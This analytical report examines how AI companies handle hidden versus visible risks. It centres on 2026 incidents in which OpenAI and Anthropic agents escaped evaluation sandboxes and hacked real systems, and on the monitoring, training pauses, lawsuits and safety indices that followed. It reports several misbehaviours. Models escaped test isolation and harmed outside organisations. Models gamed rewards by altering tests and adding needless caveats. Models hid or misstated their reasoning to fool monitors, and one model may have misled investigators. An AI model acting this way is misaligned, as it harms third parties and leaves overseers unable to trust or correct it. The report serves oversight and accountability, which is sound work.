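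Preparing for METR's outside investigation led Anthropic to find a harm that its own review had missed. This is some evidence that outside scrutiny makes a company search more thoroughly, although Anthropic itself had invited METR.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Further tests suggested that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish their task. The correction made Anthropic's models look worse, so protecting the company's image is an unlikely motive for it.

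Axios reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

### What the companies changed after July

Both companies had protections for internal work before July, but these covered evaluations poorly. Anthropic later said of its April security effort that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners.

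| | Before July 2026 | After the incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Many main training runs and most internal coding agents | Also all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI's response to alerts | On-call staff let a flagged evaluation continue | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
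| Anthropic's own evaluations | Live monitoring of some high-risk tests, but usually a later automated review of a sample | A classifier blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Anthropic's outside partners | Anthropic relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly | Partners must check isolation before each evaluation and monitor it live |

Both companies paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI stopped it for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks on models it had not yet released. It also suspended outside partners' hacking evaluations of those models and briefly suspended its own.

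Early tests gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. They suggested that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Since the measured danger rose at about the same time as the publicity, outsiders can't tell how much of the training pause each caused. Whatever part of the pause Astra prompted fits the proportion explanation.

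Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She thinks a fixed delay matters less than whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). According to the same article, market pressure will influence how long such efforts last. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months (Gioino, *We can't trust them completely*, 2026).

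### METR's investigations

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice. It shared about 1,300 transcripts with them, and they took no payment (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

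However, the investigation dealt almost entirely with what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they flag any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues therefore provide good evidence about the agents' behaviour but almost none about why OpenAI wasn't watching them.

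The investigators had too much material to read themselves in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found its analysis often unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR has called for deeper inquiries, which could take weeks or months, into whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the company's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, longer than the OpenAI investigation had. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information.

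### California's suit against OpenAI

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance.

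In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of something close to visibility bias. It alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models "but deliberately omits or removes these protections while experimenting" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). On its own this proves little, since measuring a model's abilities requires removing some protections. California's better argument is that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored signs that they had escaped. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports that claim.

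According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, investigators found unpublished failures, whereas the disclosure explanation predicts that they would find unpublished safety work. These counts may overstate how much OpenAI withheld if it published the serious incidents and left out trivial ones. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

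*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support the first point, but they don't explain why OpenAI let an evaluation continue after the June alert. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, any profits from the alleged practices, and court orders that would change how OpenAI operates.

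### The GovAI researchers' criticism

On 29 September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, criticised the companies more broadly at a briefing in Washington. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan said. He said that models inside the companies may not have gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with hacking safeguards off and doing too little red-teaming might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not say which. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they had used the model.

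Chan and Manning have ties to the AI industry. The day before the briefing, they published a paper on AI speeding up its own development, and their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

Both companies had already acknowledged in July that their models ran without the product's safeguards, and said this was necessary to measure what the models could do. Anthropic added that its models were not "helpful-only" versions and still had their safety training. These replies are a fair answer to the complaint that safeguards were off during a test, but not to the concern about ordinary internal use, where a company is trying to get work done and has no need to measure what the model can do without protections. They also don't explain why both companies watched the tests so little.

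### Did the companies respond to publicity or to new information?

Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since January, and the company had the transcripts. It began a systematic search only after a competitor's accident became public, and then found three incidents in about a day. The effort required therefore can't explain why it hadn't looked before. At first glance, the timing fits well with a bias toward addressing visible risks first.

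However, OpenAI's announcement also contained new information about how dangerous such tests were. A made-up example shows how much one report can reasonably change a company's mind. Suppose Anthropic had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that models often attacked outside systems during tests, and a 95 per cent chance that they almost never did. Suppose also that a competitor would report such an attack within a year with a probability of 80 per cent if attacks were common, and 5 per cent if they were rare. After a report, Bayes' rule gives the probability that attacks are common as

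(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.46.

The probability rises from 5 to 46 per cent, which could make a search that had seemed like a poor use of staff time seem urgent. It would rise by the same amount if OpenAI had told Anthropic in confidence, so an unbiased company would have searched just as hard after a private warning, while a biased one would have done less. No one can observe what Anthropic would have done. But the attack probably gave the companies new information, because it surprised even one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, who studies these risks for a living and published an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

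This defence works less well for OpenAI, which did get private warnings. Its staff saw agents breaking the rules in May and again in June, but the company made its largest changes only after the attack. The damage to Hugging Face was much stronger evidence of danger than the earlier signs, so some of the difference in response was justified. But when an agent reaches the internet from a test without permission, the isolation has failed, whether or not the agent has hurt anyone.

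Anthropic's search is also evidence against a bias towards visible risks, because the company was looking for harms that no victim had reported. A company that cared only about what outsiders could see would have had little reason to search its records, let alone tell organisations that had noticed nothing. Anthropic may also have been protecting itself. After 21 July, journalists and regulators were likely to ask every AI company whether its models had done the same, and a company that had already looked and come forward would be in a better position. That might explain the first search and its quick publication, but it explains less well why Anthropic went through another 481 million transcripts after the first three incidents were public.

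## Internal risk put first: Anthropic's security work and training delay

Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026 only after a competitor's accident made the news. But it says it had moved many of its product engineers to internal security three months earlier, before any of that summer's break-ins came to light. In November it also delayed training its next model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. If these accounts are right, they are the strongest evidence that an AI company can put hidden risks ahead of visible ones.

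### What Anthropic did in April

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Where necessary, this took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams paused most new features, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, they did roughly 25 to 38 person-years of work.

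The company also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customers' data. Someone with standing access can get in at any time, without asking permission for a particular task. With fewer such accounts, fewer employees can do what Linwei Ding did at Google, and fewer stolen passwords are useful to an outsider. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for an intruder who reaches the weights to send them anywhere.

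Anthropic says, "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough that well-resourced attackers would want to steal it. The company was using so many agents internally that its usual access controls and monitoring no longer suited them. It was also adding infrastructure too quickly for a security team of fixed size to keep up.

These reasons fit the proportion explanation, because the danger was rising. A model that is very good at hacking is more tempting to steal and can do more harm if stolen. Agents had also taken on much more work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Agents that write code need access to the company's systems, and an attacker could take over that access or an agent could misuse it.

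### The freeze on training environments

Anthropic's other large change in April concerned reinforcement learning, which trains models in environments. An environment is a task with automatic scoring, such as a programming problem with a set of tests. If the scoring has a flaw, a model can earn the reward without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests. This is called reward hacking, and a model rewarded for it may learn to cheat elsewhere.

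In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive caveats to its answers to score better on honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

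In April the company therefore froze all changes to the environments it used for its production models. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, staff rebuilt the system for running and reviewing these environments. They found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments and put those back only after fixing them.

To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. The experiment suggests that the freeze addressed a serious danger, but it doesn't show how much a month of repairs reduced that danger. Anthropic also admits that some faulty environments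 stayed in use because its reviewers dismissed correct warnings about them.

Outsiders could not see a badly scored training task, so the freeze is good evidence against visibility bias. Customers do notice when a model cheats on their programming work, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to fix some of these faults. But they would hardly notice if a model had learned to hide its reasoning, a fault that mainly weakens Anthropic's own ability to monitor its models.

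### How far to trust the April account

Anthropic published this account on 31 August, nearly five months after the work began and a month after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations. By then it had a strong reason to look careful. Inventing the transfer of 150 engineers would have been risky, because many employees would have known it was false, but the company could still choose what to emphasise. Anthropic had already described some of the work, its monitoring of internal coding agents, in a risk update in April.

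The figure of 150 also overstates the effort on internal risks. Those engineers worked on reliability and privacy as well as security, and reliability is a visible risk because customers quickly notice an outage. Anthropic did not say how many worked on each.

Anthropic also faced some outside pressure in April. The outside tip about contractors using Mythos Preview and Bloomberg's similar story both came that month. The security effort began before the story, but perhaps not before the tip. Specialists had also been calling for better protection of model weights since at least RAND's 2024 report. This pressure was much weaker than what AI companies faced after July, and Anthropic's stated reasons would have applied without it.

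If the account is accurate, it also supports the disclosure explanation. For nearly five months, the public knew little about a large amount of work on internal risks that Anthropic was doing or had finished. Anyone who judged the company's priorities in June by its announcements would have underestimated that work.

### Did Anthropic protect others or itself?

Protecting model weights is in a company's own interest even if outsiders never learn of a theft. Anthropic lists the theft of weights alongside that of intellectual property.

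Suppose a company has 100 units of effort to split between a visible and a hidden risk that are equally dangerous, and it feels 0.9 of the loss from the visible one. If it feels only 0.1 of the loss from the hidden one, it splits its effort 75 to 25, as before. Now suppose the hidden risk is weight theft, and the company feels 0.4 of the loss because a competitor might get its model. The ratio of visible to hidden effort becomes √(0.9/0.4) = 1.5, so the company spends 40 units on the hidden risk instead of 25, although the risk is no more visible and the company cares no more about other people.

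Anthropic admits that its April work left a gap in evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that gap fits this pattern. A thief who copies the weights hurts Anthropic, but a model that escapes from a partner's test mainly hurts whoever owns the computers it reaches. Another, more innocent explanation is that Anthropic didn't run the partners' test environments and wrongly believed they were isolated. Self-interest also doesn't fully explain the training freeze, which dealt with some faults that cost Anthropic little in sales.

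The April work is strong evidence that AI companies do not act only on risks outsiders can see, but it is weaker evidence that they will act on a hidden risk when other people would bear nearly all the harm.

### The training delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

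Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal. An attacker who tampers with a supplier's software might get into every company that uses it.

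Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay.

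Amodei also promised that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These estimates concern the speed of AI progress, but Anthropic's main aim was to protect its weights. Six weeks of security work could therefore be valuable even if it barely delays dangerous capabilities. However, if the delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days, the company is giving up less than Amodei's description suggests, which makes the delay weaker evidence of its priorities.

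The delay is hard to check from outside. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. Amodei wants the law to require AI companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Without that, he writes, "it is difficult for the public to trust what AI companies say".

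The delay also came with publicity, unlike the April work. Amodei has said that a reputation for responsible practices helps Anthropic. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that many recruits joined because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

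Even if no single incident caused the delay, the summer's incidents probably influenced it. In August, Anthropic wrote that the incidents had made the urgency of better security "even higher" than it previously believed. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that by November, researchers and industry leaders had also been calling for slower development for months. For both reasons, the delay is weaker evidence against visibility bias than the April work.

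### OpenAI's decisions after its incidents

OpenAI has also slowed down, but mostly after something went wrong. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff had seen agents breaking the rules weeks earlier, but the company did not pause training then. Altman's reaction fits Ocasio's argument that what managers pay attention to depends on the situation they are in.

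OpenAI's second pause came in September, after it disclosed that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. The following week it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

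Holding back Astra suggests that OpenAI now gives internal warnings more weight than it did before the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But by then OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny, and it announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" are not enough. He wants predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, and he wants companies to use the time to build preventative controls, which he thought still seemed missing. A fixed requirement could make companies' responses depend less on how visible a risk is, because it would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong in public.

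OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers research and internal deployment as well as products. It describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when employees use them.

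### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By late November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to stop releasing their most powerful models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, which were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. One proposal was to use future models only inside the companies, which could still sell products built with them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models entirely.

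Using a model only internally would reduce external risk, because criminals could not ask it for help through public accounts and the company would have far fewer users to monitor. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures catch up.

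But the internal risks would remain, and they would grow if the company relied on the model for more of its work. Outsiders would also lose the chance to find the model's faults by using it. This choice would tempt a company with visibility bias because it would remove the failures most likely to embarrass the company while leaving the hidden ones in place.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees still feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

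Limiting how capable models become would address internal and external risk together. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay. They want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each new level of capability. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training of a dangerous model, not only its release.

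## What public scores and published research show

Most of the evidence so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of it comes from their own accounts. Researchers who score many companies on the same questions could show whether the industry handles hidden risks worse than visible ones, but they see mostly what the companies choose to publish.

### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

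Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased model weights and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these promises by 31 December 2024.

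Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. Model weight security, for example, has three: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got one point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count.

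Two members of the research team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. If both had awarded points at random half the time, they would still have agreed on about 50 per cent, so the scores of individual companies are somewhat uncertain. The differences between commitments, however, are too large to be noise.

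| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92.2% | 1 |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34.4% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 16.7% | 11 |

Only Anthropic disclosed an insider risk programme. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators for weight security, and no company met all three.

### Why the gap is smaller than it looks

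These scores seem to fit the bias explanation well, because anyone can check whether an image carries a label, but almost no one outside a company can see how it protects its model weights.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Companies that made no images or sound automatically got full marks for labelling, while the seven that did make them averaged 83.9 per cent. The scoring lowered the average for weight security, because companies with few weights to guard got zero if they didn't describe how they guarded them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this commitment made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models. Meta also got zero, but its case is different because it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

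A fairer comparison leaves out the smaller developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), together earned all eight points awarded for weight security. That is about 44 per cent of their possible 18 points, still about half the score for labelling.

The rest of the gap could reflect either neglect or secrecy, because a company gets a point only if it does the work and publishes enough to prove it. Suppose 85 per cent of companies protected their weights well and a fifth of those published the evidence. The average score would be 17 per cent, the same as if a fifth protected their weights well and 85 per cent of those published the evidence. In the first case, the score would be low because few of the companies doing the work had published evidence of it. In the second, few companies would be doing the work,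 either because of bias or because they judged the risk to be small in 2024.

Companies had good reasons for secrecy. Full openness about security can help attackers, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The scores can therefore miss real work. Court records in the Linwei Ding case revealed that Google monitored its employees, but the scoring excluded court records, so Google got no point for detecting insider threats.

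The need for secrecy is a weaker reason to disclose nothing. At least one company met each of the three indicators based on public documents, so Wang and colleagues argue that others could disclose more without weakening their security.

### A public commitment that scored badly

Neither explanation fits the score for outside reporting well. Companies had promised to encourage outsiders to find flaws, for instance through a bug bounty, which pays people who report them. The average score was only 34.4 per cent. Secrecy can't explain that, because a bounty nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so companies have every reason to publicise one. Most companies that scored zero probably had no such programme for their AI systems. Salesforce, for example, ran a bug bounty but didn't specify that it covered AI.

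The bias explanation, at least in its simplest form, also fits the scores poorly because a bounty is a visible sign of care. A company worried about its image might still prefer not to offer one, since bounties expose hidden flaws. But if bias can explain both high and low scores for visible work, neither score is evidence for it.

Other commitments suggest that commercial value matters at least as much as visibility. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, though such work is inherently public.

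### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades are based mostly on public material, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed.

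Two of the six areas seem at first to test for visibility bias. "Current harms" covers how models behave on safety tests, how well companies protect users' privacy, and how they respond to incidents. "Existential safety" covers how companies prepare for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The earlier grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November 2025.

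| Company | Current harms, November 2025 | Current harms, June 2026 | Existential safety, November 2025 | Existential safety, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C- | C | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | D | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D- | F | F |
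| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | F |

No company scored higher on existential safety than on current harms in either edition. Among the top three, the average for current harms rose from 2.0 to about 2.2, on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0. Their average for existential safety rose from 1.0 to 1.2, so the gap stayed at about one letter grade. This comparison is rough because the institute added indicators on incidents and military use to current harms and changed some of the experts.

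xAI failed in both areas. The experts criticised it for reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of others, including children. Those harms were about as visible as a harm can be, so visibility alone evidently doesn't guarantee a good safety record.

### Why existential safety is a poor measure of internal risk

The grade for existential safety has four indicators: a company's strategy for future AI, the safety research it publishes, its support for outside researchers, and whether it monitors and controls its own use of its models. Only the last concerns what happens inside the company. A company could improve its grade by funding fellowships, which would not stop an employee from copying its model weights.

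The institute can't grade the security of model weights directly. It acknowledges that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights, and that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. The index therefore leaves out one of the most important hidden risks, and readers who treat the existential safety grade as a measure of internal risk will overlook this risk.

The grade also reflects how hard the problem is. To earn an A, a company needs a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards against loss of control. One of the experts, computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. If nobody knows how to do that yet, a company could work hard on the problem and still get a D. The grades for current harms, by contrast, rest partly on standard tests that companies already know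 how to pass.

Some current harms are also hidden. The institute says its measures probably understate harms such as psychosis and self-harm linked to chatbots, which are hard to count and to trace to a company.

The experts who graded Anthropic received their evidence on 3 June 2026. By then the company had found the gap on its contractor platforms and begun its April security effort, but it did not give full accounts of either until August. The grade therefore left out one of Anthropic's largest known failures and one of its largest known efforts on internal risk.

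Published promises can also be a poor guide to what a company will do. The experts criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The new promise depends on what competitors do. Less than five months after the index came out, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training.

A company can raise its grade by being more open, even if its practices stay the same, because completing the institute's survey is one of the indicators. Meta completed the survey for the first time in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped completing it and fell from fourth to seventh. Both changes also had other causes, such as Meta's more detailed safety framework and the incidents involving Grok. But a company that wants a better grade has more reason to work on what the index measures than on security measures it doesn't publish, much as nursing homes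 favoured the aspects of care that had public scores.

### What companies said about internal use

The survey asked three questions about internal deployment. The first was whether outside experts had finished their safety tests before or after the model was in broad use within the company. OpenAI answered "after", and one other company answered "before". The other two were about the testing and safeguards a company requires for internal use. The Future of Life Institute had asked the same questions in November 2025, so OpenAI's answers can be compared over time.

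| Question | OpenAI, November 2025 | OpenAI, mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did outside testers finish? | After broad internal use began | After broad internal use began |
| What does internal use require? | Extra safeguards for models at the "Critical" level of danger, which none had reached | More work on tests and safeguards as models reach the lower "High" level of hacking ability |
| Which safeguards are in place? | Referred to the answer above | A monitoring system that covers all standard internal coding agents |

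OpenAI thus began paying more attention to internal use before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. This supports the proportion explanation, because the change probably reflects its models getting better at hacking rather than a stricter standard. OpenAI's safety policy had required safeguards for large-scale internal use at the "High" level since April 2025.

The order of testing is harder to defend. If outsiders test a model only after employees have begun using it widely, their findings come too late to prevent harm in the meantime. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use first. But one of OpenAI's testing arrangements does go beyond the usual checks before release. METR was already working with OpenAI on regular, longer assessments of risks such as loss of control, which is partly why it did not test GPT-5.5 directly.

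None of the three questions was about evaluation runs, where the break-ins of 2026 began, so OpenAI could accurately describe its monitoring of coding agents without revealing that it didn't cover those runs. Researchers can ask only about the hidden risks they have thought of, and in spring 2026 neither the institute nor the companies had paid enough attention to this one.

Anthropic's answer on safeguards was too vague to show whether its system was carefully designed or uneven. The company said it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product surface, the classifier, the type of harm and the use.

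### Which companies have a public plan for monitoring

Under the indicator for internal monitoring, the Future of Life Institute found public commitments at four of the nine companies:

- OpenAI described the monitoring of internal coding agents that it already had in place.
- Anthropic promised to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for misbehaviour by people or models. It listed stricter measures, such as dividing up internal access, only as recommendations for the whole industry.
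- Google DeepMind said it would consider risky internal uses when a model shows certain abilities related to deception, and add safeguards if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable.
- Meta promised to assess the potential for catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and, where appropriate, give the authorities a summary.

Google DeepMind's commitment was part of an expansion of its safety framework in April 2026. The summer's incidents came later, so they can't have prompted it. But several companies were revising their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and pressure from regulators is also a form of outside attention.

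The institute found no public monitoring plan at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI or Z.ai. But Z.ai said in the survey that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses it for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs live. It also said its requirements for internal use were less strict than those for public release. If these answers are true, Z.ai had substantial safeguards that it left out of its public documents, as the disclosure explanation predicts. The institute can't verify the answers, and Z.ai still got an F for existential safety.

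Five companies responded in November 2025, and some of their answers are less reassuring. One said it had no formal requirements for managing the risks of internal use. Another said it required the same effort for internal use as for public release. The companies differ so much that an industry average would be a poor guide to any one of them.

### Whistleblowing policies and what happens after a report

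Employees are often the only people who could tell outsiders about a hidden risk, so protecting them matters more for such risks than for a chatbot's public mistakes. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute rated whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ways to report and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 |
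| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| How the company investigates | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies can easily publish a promise that employees may report concerns, and the promise reassures readers, but outsiders rarely see an investigation. The scores therefore look like a small example of visibility bias. However, the institute gave zero wherever it found no information, and companies may have detailed investigation procedures that they don't publish. The 2026 edition found the same weakness in the later stages of the process.

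Some dangers will stay hidden unless the company itself reports them. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to tell outside authorities when a model proves too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

### Published research neglects harms from products in use

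Counts of research papers suggest a different imbalance. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that company researchers concentrate on models before release and neglect the harm that products do once people use them. This seems to contradict the bias explanation, because products in use cause most of the harm that outsiders can see.

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's models, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies, and sorted these into eight categories. Company research was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

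They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms. In the counts below, each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Influence on behaviour, such as flattery or addiction | 6 | 16 |
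| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

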